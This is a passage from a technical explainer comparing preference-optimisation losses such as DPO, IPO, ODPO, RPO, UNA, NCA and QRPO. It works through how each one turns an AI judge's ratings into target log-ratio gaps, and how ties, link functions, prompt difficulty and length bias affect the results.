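This gives 2.2 for p = 0.9, 4.6 for p = 0.99 and infinity for p = 1. Human graders disagree often enough to keep p below 1. An AI judge with greedy decoding normally gives the same verdict every time, so p is 1 for every pair it doesn't rate as a tie. Then only the judge's conflicting verdicts on similar pairs limit how far the policy widens the gap in log-ratios.

The formula also treats a consistent preference as if it were a strong one. In the section on finer scores, answers A and B had expected ratings of 3.7 and 4.3. If ties count as half a win, B's sampled rating wins 74% of the time, so the formula sets βg to 1.05, although the expected ratings differ by only 0.6. If the judge had the same expected ratings but less random error, the formula would set an even larger gap.

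In practice, the gap stays finite because the gradient that widens it shrinks as the gap grows. This gradient is proportional to σ(−βg), which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 once βg reaches 3. The final gap therefore depends on when training stops.

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, has a target that the policy can reach:

loss = (g − 1/(2β))²

IPO gives every pair the same target gap in log-ratios, 1/(2β), and its squared loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares this loss with that of direct preference optimisation (DPO) in a small example with three ranked answers. DPO's loss keeps pushing the best answer towards a probability of 1 whatever the value of β, while the squared loss stops. But like DPO, IPO ignores the size of the rating gap.

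### Losses that use the size of the gap

A developer can replace the verdict "the first answer is better" with a probability c that it is better, called a soft label:

loss = −c · log σ(βg) − (1 − c) · log σ(−βg)

This loss is smallest when βg = log [ c / (1 − c) ]. If the developer passes the rating gap through the logistic curve, so that c = σ(ηd), the target becomes g = ηd/β. With η = 1, this is the straight line g = d/β given by the KL-penalised optimum.

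Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) fits the gap directly, using some measure of distance between βg and ηd. Sun and colleagues compare two such measures:

squared distance = ½ (βg − ηd)²

KL distance = KL between the yes/no probabilities σ(ηd) and σ(βg)

Both losses are smallest at g = ηd/β. The KL version differs from the soft-label loss only by a term that doesn't depend on the policy, so the two train the policy identically. If η is very large, σ(ηd) is close to 1 for every untied pair, and the KL version turns into direct preference optimisation.

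Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, take a different route. Their method, ODPO, demands a margin m that grows with the rating gap:

loss = −log σ(βg − m), with m = α · log d

Direct preference optimisation can be read as multiplying each answer's log-ratio by β, adding random noise, and maximising the probability that the better answer still has the higher total. ODPO maximises the probability that the better answer's total is higher by more than a margin m. With α = 1, m is 0 for a one-point rating gap and 1.39 for a four-point gap.

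The margin changes how strongly training pushes the two log-ratios apart. It is not a target, because the loss keeps falling beyond it. At the start of training, a rating gap of d gives a gradient weight of d/(1 + d), which is 0.5 for a one-point gap and 0.8 for a four-point gap. For expected ratings of 4.01 and 4.00, the weight is only 0.01, so the difference has little effect under ODPO, whereas GRPO can turn it into a full-sized advantage.

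The table shows each method's target log-ratio gap when β, η and α are all 1. The last column compares how strongly each method pushes on the two gaps at the start of training.

| Method | Ratings tie | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 | Starting push, gap of 4 relative to gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | no target | infinite | infinite | 1.0 |
| IPO | no target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
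| ODPO | no target | infinite (margin 0) | infinite (margin 1.39) | 1.6 |
| Soft labels σ(d), or RPO with KL distance | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.1 |
| RPO with squared distance | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |

### What happens to ties

Direct preference optimisation, IPO and ODPO need a winner, so developers usually drop tied pairs. The policy then learns nothing about the odds between the two answers, which can drift as training changes other answers. Soft labels and RPO can keep tied pairs by setting a target log-ratio gap of 0. Training then pulls the odds back to those of the reference policy, as the KL-penalised optimum requires.

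Dropping ties also distorts what the policy learns from the remaining pairs. Suppose a consistent judge rounds exact scores to whole numbers, and quality is spread evenly over the scale. When the exact scores of two answers differ by half a point, their ratings tie half the time and differ by one point the other half. A policy that can't tell these cases apart has to fit both with one intermediate log-ratio gap.

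If the developer drops the ties, the better answer wins every remaining pair, and the target gap for direct preference optimisation is again infinite. If the developer breaks ties at random, the better answer wins 75% of the time when the true difference is 0.5 points, and the target is 1.10. For true differences of 0.2 and 0.8 points, the targets are 0.41 and 2.20, so the target grows faster than the difference. For RPO with squared distance, the target is the average rating gap, which equals the true difference in all three cases. The KL version comes close, with targets of 0.19, 0.47 and 0.78.

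Rounding alone need not stop a policy from learning the right gaps on average, provided that ties stay in the data and the judge's boundaries between rating levels fall at random relative to the answers' quality. If nearly all the answers get the same rating, the ties carry no information to average.

### Gaps that have to add up

A policy's log-ratio gaps are additive, so if answer A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Some losses set targets that break this rule. For three ranked answers, IPO with β = 1 sets a target of 0.5 for each of the three gaps, which no policy can meet. The closest fit has gaps of 0.33 between A and B, 0.33 between B and C, and 0.67 between A and C.

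Direct comparisons can also break the rule. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a βg of about 1. These add up to about 2, so the judge should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If it does so 95% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three figures, even though the judge ranks the answers consistently. Direct preference optimisation relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that such scores exist.

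Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch with what they call triangle-curl. To compute it, they add the log-odds of the judge's preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A, square the sum, and average over random triples of answers. They prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences. When it isn't zero, part of the loss comes from the mismatch, and a larger network can't remove that part. Under additional assumptions, it is at least a positive constant times the triangle-curl.

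Ratings given to one answer at a time avoid the problem, because their differences always add up. But a developer can reintroduce it by setting targets for βg that aren't proportional to the rating gap. Suppose the soft label is 0.75 for a one-point gap and 0.85 for a two-point gap. The targets for βg are then 1.10 and 1.73, but two one-point steps add up to 2.20.

If the target depends only on the rating gap, it must be proportional to that gap for the targets to add up. A developer who thinks the levels are unevenly spaced should therefore assign each level a value and use the differences between values as targets. If the step from 3 to 4 matters twice as much as the step from 4 to 5, the levels 3, 4 and 5 could have the values 0, 2 and 3. The target gaps are then 2 and 1 for the single steps and 3 for the two steps together.

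### Learning the spacing from data

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the spacing between grades when people rate how much better one answer is than another on a scale from −3 to +3. Earlier methods had to be given a number for each label. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better".

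Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. A reward model scores both answers, and s is the difference between the scores. Cut-points divide the possible values of s into intervals, one for each label. The model assumes

P(label is k or lower) = σ(t_k − s)

where t_k is the cut-point above label k. Training adjusts the reward model and the cut-points together so that the labels people chose become as probable as possible.

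Suppose "slightly better" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3.5, and "much better" covers everything above 3.5. A pair that always gets the label "slightly better" then has a target of 1.0, the middle of its interval, and a pair that always gets "better" has a target of 2.5. "Much better" has no upper boundary, so a pair that always gets that label has an infinite target, as in direct preference optimisation.

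The data may also not determine the overall scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up all the scores and cut-points by the same factor always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large cut-points. When every pair is in its correct interval, the labels determine the relative sizes of the gaps and the penalty determines their overall size.

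They trained reward models from three base models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, which makes 12 comparisons. The version with symmetric cut-points, in which "slightly worse" mirrors "slightly better", had the highest average score in seven of them. Methods with hand-picked numbers scored highest in four, and another version with learned cut-points scored highest in one.

On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting cut-points to finished reward models instead achieved at best 16.1% and 48.7%. Guessing among seven labels would be right 14% of the time, so fitting the cut-points afterwards barely beat chance at predicting the exact label.

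Consistently shifting labels by one level, even throughout the training data, barely changed the results, because the learned cut-points could move with the labels. A judge whose comparisons are consistently too harsh or too generous might therefore do little damage. The team also reports that, on pairs the reward model got wrong, the average score gap was 87% smaller than with a standard Bradley-Terry model. Part of that drop could come from the penalty, which shrinks all the scores.

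These results concern reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues outline an extension to direct preference optimisation but leave it for future work. Their cut-points apply to verdicts on pairs, not to individual ratings. A developer could use the difference between two ratings as the label, but a 5 against a 4 would get the same label as a 2 against a 1, so the method couldn't learn that one of these steps is larger.

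### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in which people rated each of two answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. The correlation between the difference in ratings and the strength of the preference was 0.90, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences went with a rating gap of 3 or 4.

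When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A target log-ratio gap of 0 would be wrong for those pairs and about right for the other tied pairs.

The extra information made little difference to reward models. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Training on the ratings and then on the preferences raised the score to 93.7, so the two kinds of data were partly complementary.

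How the loss used preference strength mattered more. Ignoring the strength gave a score of 91.5, and so did using it as a margin inside the logistic curve. Multiplying the loss by the strength, so that a strong preference counted like several copies of a weak one, gave 92.7. This weighting doesn't change a pair's target gap in log-ratios. It only gives the pair more influence when pairs pull the model in different directions.

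### When the assumed curve is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring the better answer is a logistic function of the difference in quality. Papers on preference learning call this the link function. Direct preference optimisation uses its inverse to convert how often an answer wins into a log-ratio gap, so the gaps will be wrong if the link function is.

Kallus (2025) tested this in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* with simulated judges whose curve is the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and one shifted right. With a large shift, the judge chooses almost at random when the difference between two responses is small, but almost always picks the better one when the difference is large. The table shows what direct preference optimisation would infer from this judge's preferences at the largest shift in the experiment, given unlimited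 data.

| True difference in reward | How often the better answer wins | Inferred βg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.76 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.69 |

The true differences are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, but the inferred gaps are in the ratio 1 to 12 to 28. Changing β multiplies all three gaps by the same factor, so no value of β can correct them. Without the shift, the inferred gaps would be 4, 8 and 12, and a different β could correct them completely.

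In the main simulation, Kallus trained a small network on 1,000 comparisons to choose among ten actions, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the shift grew, direct preference optimisation earned less reward. Kallus compared the policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, adjusting β after training to reach it, so a badly chosen β doesn't fully explain the loss of reward.

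The method that did best throughout estimates the curve during training. For any pair, it calculates how often the first answer won in other pairs with a similar log-ratio gap. The curve and the policy can be learned together because the gaps must add up across any three answers, so the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. A different curve could explain the same verdicts with different gaps, but if the answers are varied enough, the new gaps add up only if they are the old ones multiplied by a single factor. A limit on the KL divergence then sets that factor.

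Kallus repeated the test with Qwen3-0.6B, using answers to 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the same artificial curves turned the score differences into verdicts. Direct preference optimisation again got worse as the curve moved away from logistic, and the alternatives held up better. Because each setting had only four runs, Kallus advises reading this result qualitatively. Neither test shows how far a real AI judge's curve is from logistic.

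*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) goes further and avoids choosing a link. It changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and has the judge compare batches of output from the old and new versions. If the new version wins most of the comparisons, the policy takes a step in that direction, and otherwise it steps the opposite way. The method uses only the judgment of which version is better, so it works with any link that rises with the difference in quality.

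Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it. But the number of steps their guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and language models have billions. The guarantee is also weaker when the judge hardly favours slightly better output, which is a common problem with coarse ratings. Because the method maximises average reward, it doesn't set a particular gap between two answers.

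### Can tuning β make up for the wrong link?

β can correct the overall size of the gaps but not their proportions. The choice of link should therefore matter most when the training pairs have very different rating gaps, and clustered ratings leave little room for that. Take the judge that gives 10% of answers a 6, 20% a 7, 40% an 8 and 30% a 9. Among random pairs whose ratings differ, 63% differ by one point, 29% by two and 9% by three. If every untied pair differed by one point, soft labels, RPO and IPO would all aim at a single gap, and tuning β could make it the same for all of them. Apart from the path training takes, they would differ only in how they handle ties.

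Tang and colleagues found that much of the difference between losses that use only the order of two responses disappears when β is tuned for each loss. On a summarisation task, they trained policies with six losses, including those of direct preference optimisation and IPO, over a wide range of β, and measured quality with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The best results were similar for all six and came at similar KL divergences, but the best β was about 1 for the two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, with PaLM 2 as the judge, choosing β well mattered more than choosing the loss.

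The losses behave alike partly because they have nearly the same shape when log-ratio gaps are small. Early in training, direct preference optimisation acts like a squared loss with half the β. When the gaps are larger, the shapes differ, and a squared loss restrains the policy more.

Losses that use the size of the gap have mostly done no better. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on answers scored by a large reward model, then evaluated the trained models with the same reward model. The table shows win rates against the starting model on test prompts similar to those used in training, with β tuned for each method.

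| Method | Uses the size of the gap | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | no | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO with KL distance | yes | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO with squared distance | yes | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Both versions of RPO have the same target gaps, yet their win rates differ by 5.8 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger one. The differences between the KL version and direct preference optimisation are only 1.4 and 3.0 points, even though their targets are completely different. So how a loss moves the model towards its target seems to matter more than the target itself. With squared distance, the gradient is four times as large for a gap of 4 as for a gap of 1, so a few pairs with large gaps may dominate training. That would also explain why IPO's squared loss, which has the same target for every pair, did well in the experiments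 of Tang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using the human preferences. Direct preference optimisation scored 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in its standard form, 41.1% with a margin for the strength of the preference and 41.0% with the loss multiplied by the strength. These differences are well below the standard error of about 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning on newly sampled answers, scored by the team's best reward model, reached 57.6%, a much larger gain than any from changing the loss.

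The best evidence for using the gap comes from ODPO, and it is strongest when data are scarce. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, direct preference optimisation barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

In another of their tests, which trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the advantage may have come from ignoring weak pairs. The reward ran from 0 for a clearly negative review to 2 for a clearly positive one. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5, so their starting push was at most one third. For reviews with opposite sentiments, the push was between one half and two thirds. A developer could get a similar effect from direct preference optimisation by dropping the pairs with the closest rewards.

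The test most like training on a judge's ratings used summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. At five sampling temperatures, ODPO's summaries beat those from direct preference optimisation in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons. The average lead is small, and it is uncertain because each figure comes from only 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points.

None of these experiments compared links on an AI judge's whole-number ratings. To test this, a researcher could have one judge rate a fixed set of answers from 1 to 5, then train policies with each loss over a wide range of β. People would then compare policies with the same KL divergence rather than the same β, because a single value of β would favour whichever loss it suits.

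Two controls would show whether the size of the gap carries useful information. The first is to shuffle the gap sizes among the untied pairs but leave the winners unchanged. If RPO did as well with shuffled gaps, it would be gaining nothing from their size. The second is to replace the levels 1 to 5 with unevenly spaced values, such as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. If the best policies were equally good with both sets of values, tuning β would be compensating for the choice of link.

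The researcher should also measure the trained policies' log-ratio gaps on new pairs, grouped by rating gap. RPO's target gap is four times as large for ratings of 5 and 1 as for ratings of 5 and 4, while IPO's is the same for both. If the ratio between these two measured gaps were similar under both losses, the difference in targets would have had little effect on the trained policies.

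## How to match a single rating without a comparison

Z(x) cancels in losses on pairs of answers, but not when training uses a single rated answer. The answer's target log-ratio then depends on Z(x), and therefore on how well the reference policy usually does on that prompt.

This example uses two prompts, with β = 1. The easy prompt has the rating probabilities from the earlier worked example, and the hard prompt has those probabilities in reverse order.

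| Prompt | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Break-even rating | Target for an answer rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4.09 | 0.91 times as likely |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.79 | 3.4 times as likely |

A rating of 4 should make an answer slightly less likely on the easy prompt but more than three times as likely on the hard one. A training example with only the prompt, the answer and the rating doesn't show which case applies.

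Developers still have good reasons to train on single ratings. Users often give a thumbs up or down to one answer and never see another. Matrenok and colleagues also point out that a loss on pairs only widens the gap between two answers, so it can lower the probability of both, and the lost probability may go to answers that nobody has rated. A fixed target for each answer specifies how far the policy should move its probability.

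Averaging exp(rating/β) over answers sampled from the reference policy gives an estimate of Z(x), but rare high ratings dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples per prompt when scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1.

Z(x) is much easier to estimate on a five-level scale, because only five frequencies matter, but rare 5s can still throw the estimate off. On the hard prompt, 82% of ten-answer samples contain no 5. With β = 0.1, missing the 5s lowers the estimate of log Z(x) by about 8.6, which makes every target too high by the same amount. Another method, DRO, learns Z(x) jointly with the policy, which requires training a second model.

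### Treating Z(x) as 1

UNA, a 2024 method from Wang and colleagues, leaves Z(x) out. It rescales ratings from 1 to 5 into scores from 0 to 1 and passes the log-ratio through the logistic curve σ, so that both lie in the same range:

loss = [ σ(β · log-ratio) − score ]²

For thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, Wang and colleagues also try cross-entropy. This is the soft-label loss from the previous section, with the score as the label and the answer's log-ratio in place of the gap. They rule out cross-entropy for graded scores, but it works for any score between 0 and 1. Both losses are smallest when β · log-ratio equals log [ score / (1 − score) ]. If ratings of 1 to 5 are converted to evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, the targets are minus infinity for a 1, −1.10 for a 2, 0 for a 3, +1.10 for a 4 and plus infinity for a 5.

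The derivation of UNA includes a term that can vary between prompts, which Wang and colleagues set to zero. In an appendix, they show that this term equals β · log Z(x), so setting it to zero means assuming that Z(x) is 1 for every prompt. Together with the rescaling, this makes 3 the break-even rating on every prompt.

On the easy prompt, no policy can meet these targets. With β = 1, the targets for the answers rated 2, 3 and 4 add up to 163% of the probability, before counting the answers rated 5. On the hard prompt they add up to only 64%. UNA therefore pushes up the probability of most answers to easy prompts and pushes down that of most answers to hard ones. If answers to easy prompts share a feature, such as being short and factual, the policy could learn to favour that feature on all prompts.

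The logistic curve also stretches the ends of the scale, which the judge's ratings don't justify. Going from 3 to 4 raises the target by 1.10, while going from 4 to 5 raises it to infinity. Averaged ratings show the same effect more gradually. Going from 4.0 to 4.25 adds 0.37, while going from 4.5 to 4.75 adds 0.76.

As in direct preference optimisation, the push towards these infinite targets weakens during training. Once σ(β · log-ratio) reaches 0.95 for a response rated 5, squared error pushes it upwards with only 2% of the starting force, and cross-entropy with 10%.

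Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. On six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, UNA with graded scores averaged 32.4%, compared with 29.9% for direct preference optimisation and 29.6% for KTO, an existing method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Nearly all of UNA's lead over direct preference optimisation came from one benchmark, IFEval (40.8% against 27.3%). On the other five, UNA averaged 30.7% and direct preference optimisation 30.4%. The graded version also used a learning rate twenty times that of the other methods, so it may simply have moved further from the starting model.

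A comparison on HelpSteer2, another dataset with graded ratings, is more encouraging. Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 8.8% with graded scores, 7.4% when UNA used binary labels and 3.7% with direct preference optimisation. For a Llama model, the figures were 7.9%, 4.0% and 2.1%.

UNA also trained faster than PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. With a small policy and a reward model scoring new answers, UNA took 5.5 hours and PPO took 20. The UNA policy scored higher on the same six benchmarks (21.7% against 16.8%), but the untrained model had scored 21.9%, so UNA's advantage was that it lowered the score less than PPO did.

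### Rating several answers to the same prompt

If a prompt has several rated answers, they provide a rough standard for how hard it is. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, turn the ratings of K answers into weights that add up to one:

w_i = exp(r_i / α) / [ exp(r_1 / α) + … + exp(r_K / α) ]

The temperature α controls how strongly the weights favour the top rating. The first of two losses, InfoNCA, applies the same formula to the policy's scaled log-ratios and uses cross-entropy to match the result to the weights. It fixes only the gaps between the answers, so Z(x) cancels. The second, NCA, gives each answer its own target:

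loss = −Σ [ w_i · log σ(t_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−t_i) ], with t_i = β · log-ratio of answer i

The first term raises the answer's probability and the second lowers it. They balance when t_i = log(K · w_i), so an answer becomes more likely if its weight is above average. The KL-penalised optimum gives the same target if the K answers are used to estimate Z(x).

The table applies this to the four vitamin D answers, which GPT-4 rated 3, 4, 5 and 5.

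| α | Weight of the 3 | Weight of the 4 | Weight of each 5 | NCA target t for the 4 | NCA target t for each 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.53 | +0.47 |
| 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.49 | −2.4 | +0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −99 | +0.69 |

Tied answers get equal weight at every temperature. If all four tie, each has a weight of 0.25 and a target of 0, whether the judge gave them all a 5 or all a 1. This removes the effect of prompt difficulty, but it also leaves equally bad answers as likely as they were.

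Rating an answer one point higher multiplies its weight by exp(1/α), or 2.7 at α = 1. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.01 by default, which makes the factor about 10^43. A single 9 then gets essentially all the weight when compared with any practical number of 8s, and even two answers with expected ratings of 4.01 and 4.00 get 73% and 27% of the weight. At this setting the method uses little more than which answer is best. Chen and colleagues show that with two answers, InfoNCA becomes direct preference optimisation as α approaches zero.

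The gains of InfoNCA and NCA on UltraFeedback probably come from using all four answers, and hardly at all from the size of the rating gaps. Starting from Mistral-7B, InfoNCA scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench and NCA 7.52, compared with 7.34 for a baseline that used direct preference optimisation on the best answer and one random other. In human comparisons with that baseline, InfoNCA won 56.9% and NCA 59.4%. But direct preference optimisation also won 58.1% when it paired the best answer with each of the other three, although it scored only 7.22 on MT-Bench. Performance was also more sensitive to β than to α in a search over both settings.

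Using four answers instead of two raised the average over the two methods and two benchmarks from 81.9 to 83.5. But four is still a small sample, so an answer's target depends a lot on the other three. With α = 1, an answer rated 4 has a target of −0.53 next to a 3 and two 5s, but +0.64 next to three 3s. Z(x) is an average over the reference policy's own answers, but UltraFeedback's answers came from a pool of other models, so those answers estimate it well only if the other models perform about as well as the reference policy.

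NCA's individual targets seem to help most where good answers are rare. In training on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems, direct preference optimisation lowered the probability of the preferred solutions, whereas NCA raised it. NCA increased a Mixtral model's average score on eight reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks from 56.3% to 57.9%, while direct preference optimisation reduced it to 50.1%. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, now includes NCA as an option.

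### Replacing the rating with a rank

Matrenok and colleagues took another route in July 2025 with quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). This is the regression on percentile ranks that the developers of Apertus later used. The loss is

loss = [ rank − β · log Z − β · log-ratio ]²

If ties are negligible, the reference policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, however easy or hard it is. Z is then the average of exp(rank/β) over an even spread, which is

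Z = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

or about 1.72 at β = 1. A developer needs sampled answers only to find the ranks. The optimal policy behaves roughly like one that writes 1/β + 1 answers and keeps the best, so β = 0.1 corresponds to picking the best of eleven.

The break-even rank is β · log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. Training should make answers above this rank more likely and answers below it less likely. One experiment used a dataset whose preferred answers had an average rank of 0.91 and whose rejected answers averaged 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With β at 0.01 or below, both became less likely, as predicted, since the break-even rank is then above 0.91.

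For the main comparison, Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. SimPO is a variant of direct preference optimisation that divides log-probabilities by answer length. REBEL uses a squared error to fit the gap in log-ratios to the gap in rewards. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and data | Direct preference optimisation | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
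|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO matched or beat the other methods in every row, but its lead over SimPO was small or absent for Mistral. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimisation and 20.9% before training.

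QRPO's chat results didn't depend much on precise ranks. The best models used one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback, so the estimated rank could take only two values on Magpie-Air and four on UltraFeedback. More reference answers steadily improved results when the policy trained on samples from the reference policy itself, because those samples are close in quality to the reference answers and a crude rank can't separate them.

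### Ranks from a five-level judge

All of these rewards came from a reward model or from test results, which Matrenok and colleagues treat as continuous. They say that the formula for Z breaks down when a reward has only a few possible values, because the ranks are then no longer evenly spread. For fewer than about ten values, they derive a separate formula from the frequency p_k of each rating:

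Z(x) = Σ p_k · exp( (p_1 + … + p_k) / β )

They include it for completeness, and they leave open how much noise the method would suffer in this case.

On the easy prompt, the ratings 1 to 5 have ranks of 0.02, 0.10, 0.35, 0.80 and 1.00, because tied answers all get the highest rank in their group. At β = 1, the formula for discrete ratings gives a Z of 2.01 instead of 1.72, because ties raise the average rank from one half to (1 + tie probability)/2, which is 0.66 here.

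The difference is harmless at β = 1, where it makes every target log-ratio 0.16 too high. At β = 0.1, it isn't:

| Rating | Rank | Target with the even-spread formula | Implied share of answers | Target with the separate formula | Implied share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.02 times as likely | 0.4% | 0.01 times | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.35 times | 61% | 0.52 times | 23% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 10 times | 200% | 3.8 times | 77% |

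The true break-even rank is 0.87, but the even-spread formula puts it at 0.77, so it raises the probability of answers rated 4 that should become less likely. Its targets for the answers rated 5 also add up to 200% of the policy's output. No policy can reach that total, but training starts by moving towards these targets. The error grows as β shrinks, because the formula's target for top-ranked answers approaches 1/β times their starting probability, while answers that start at 20% of the output can become at most five times as likely.

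Complete ties are the worst case. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same rating, even a 1, all the answers have a rank of 1.00. At β = 0.1, the even-spread formula then gives a target that would make each answer ten times as likely. The separate formula correctly gives a target of 0.

A longer scale doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The judge in the section on rating scales gave only 6s, 7s, 8s and 9s on a 1 to 10 scale, and its tie probability was 0.30, about the same as the 0.31 on the easy prompt. Developers should therefore choose the formula based on the values a judge uses, not the length of its scale.

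The separate formula again requires an estimate for each prompt. If the true share of 5s is 20%, an estimate from ten reference answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Tied answers could instead get the middle of their range of ranks rather than the top. On the easy prompt, this brings Z to 1.71 at β = 1, almost exactly what the even-spread formula assumes. At β = 0.1, the targets add up to 80% of the probability, much closer to the correct 100% than the 261% they reach with the usual ranks.

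*Apertus* keeps the even-spread formula, but its judge's expected ratings seldom tie. It also compares the five best answers because, in a test on answers that a language model had made worse in stages, comparisons recovered the order slightly better than expected ratings did. Comparing all the answers would have taken more compute.

Even without ties, a rank doesn't measure quality. Using ranks avoids the assumption that rating levels are equally spaced, but the spacing then depends on how often the reference policy receives each rating. A 5 outranks a 4 by 0.20 on the easy prompt and by only 0.02 on the hard one. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a 5 over a 4 by 7.4 on the easy prompt and by 1.2 on the hard one. The method therefore gives excellent answers the smallest advantage over good ones on prompts where excellent answers are rarest. Matrenok and colleagues allow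 a further function to be applied to the rank, which could stretch the top of the range, but the developer would have to choose that function.

### How length bias gets through

UNA, noise contrastive alignment and QRPO use the judge's rating uncorrected, so they pass on any bonus it includes for length. Ranks can magnify that bonus. Suppose 45% of the reference answers have expected ratings spread evenly over a one-point range, and a judge adds 0.2 points to a padded answer within that range. The padded answer then ranks above another 9% of the reference answers, and with β = 0.1 its target odds rise by a factor of 2.5. If all the answers to a prompt lie within 0.2 points of each other, the same bonus can lift the worst one to the top rank. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in this way.

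Matrenok and colleagues report less length bias with QRPO and REBEL than with direct preference optimisation and SimPO. But their reward model, ArmoRM, had been trained to counteract length bias, and they suspect that converting its scores into preferences reintroduced the bias. A judge without that training would not offer the same protection. Their results also show signs of length bias with QRPO. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback had an ordinary win rate of 65.6%, nearly 16 points above its length-controlled win rate, whereas for the model trained with direct preference optimisation the ordinary rate was 5 points below the length-controlled one.

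The Apertus developers also divided β by the length of each answer, which consistently improved results for both QRPO and direct preference optimisation. Their β of 5 becomes 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token one. The long answer must then outrank 95% of the reference answers before training aims to raise its probability, compared with 77% for the short one. But at the top rank, training aims to make the long answer 100 times as likely and the short one 10 times. If a judge's bias puts padded answers in the top ranks, this normalisation raises their target probability further.
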